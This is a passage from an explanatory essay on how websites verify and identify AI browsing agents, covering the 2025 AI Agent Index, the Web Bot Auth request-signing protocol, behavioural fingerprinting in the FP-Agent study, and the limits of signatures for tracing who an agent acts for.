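*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found only one that signed its requests to websites, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

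Records for the user were more common. Ten of the agents showed a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed a summary of their reasoning. The index relies on public documents and letters to the developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments, so it may have missed unpublished features. Still, it suggests that developers had put more effort into showing users what happened than into proving it to outsiders.

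Request signing has spread since then, mainly through a protocol called Web Bot Auth. A website fetches the sender's public key from a published directory and uses it to check the signature on the request. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company is testing the protocol with some of the agents on its infrastructure. Search Engine Journal lists Akamai, Cloudflare and Amazon's AgentCore Browser as supporters.

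Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and a co-author at Google published a version of the specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in August (Meunier and Major, 2026). An IETF working group adopted the work in September, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, but it is still a draft. It is further along than the individual proposals for signed delegation chains, which no working group is known to have adopted.

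Signing remains voluntary. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in forums on a test website. Cloudflare's detection recognised one of them, while a program trained on how the agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse recognised all seven. Recognising agents by their behaviour could help a shop decide which ones to let in, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute, because a typing pattern may reveal which product placed an order but not which company ran it. The next version of the product may also type differently.

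Even a signed request would give U only part of the answer. With what Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls signed agents, an end user directs the agent, but the platform that hosts the agent's browser signs the requests. If C ran on such a platform, the shop could verify which platform sent the order, but not that C was working for B or that B was working for A. Web Bot Auth also signs only part of each request, so the signature doesn't cover the number of laptops unless that part includes the body of the order.
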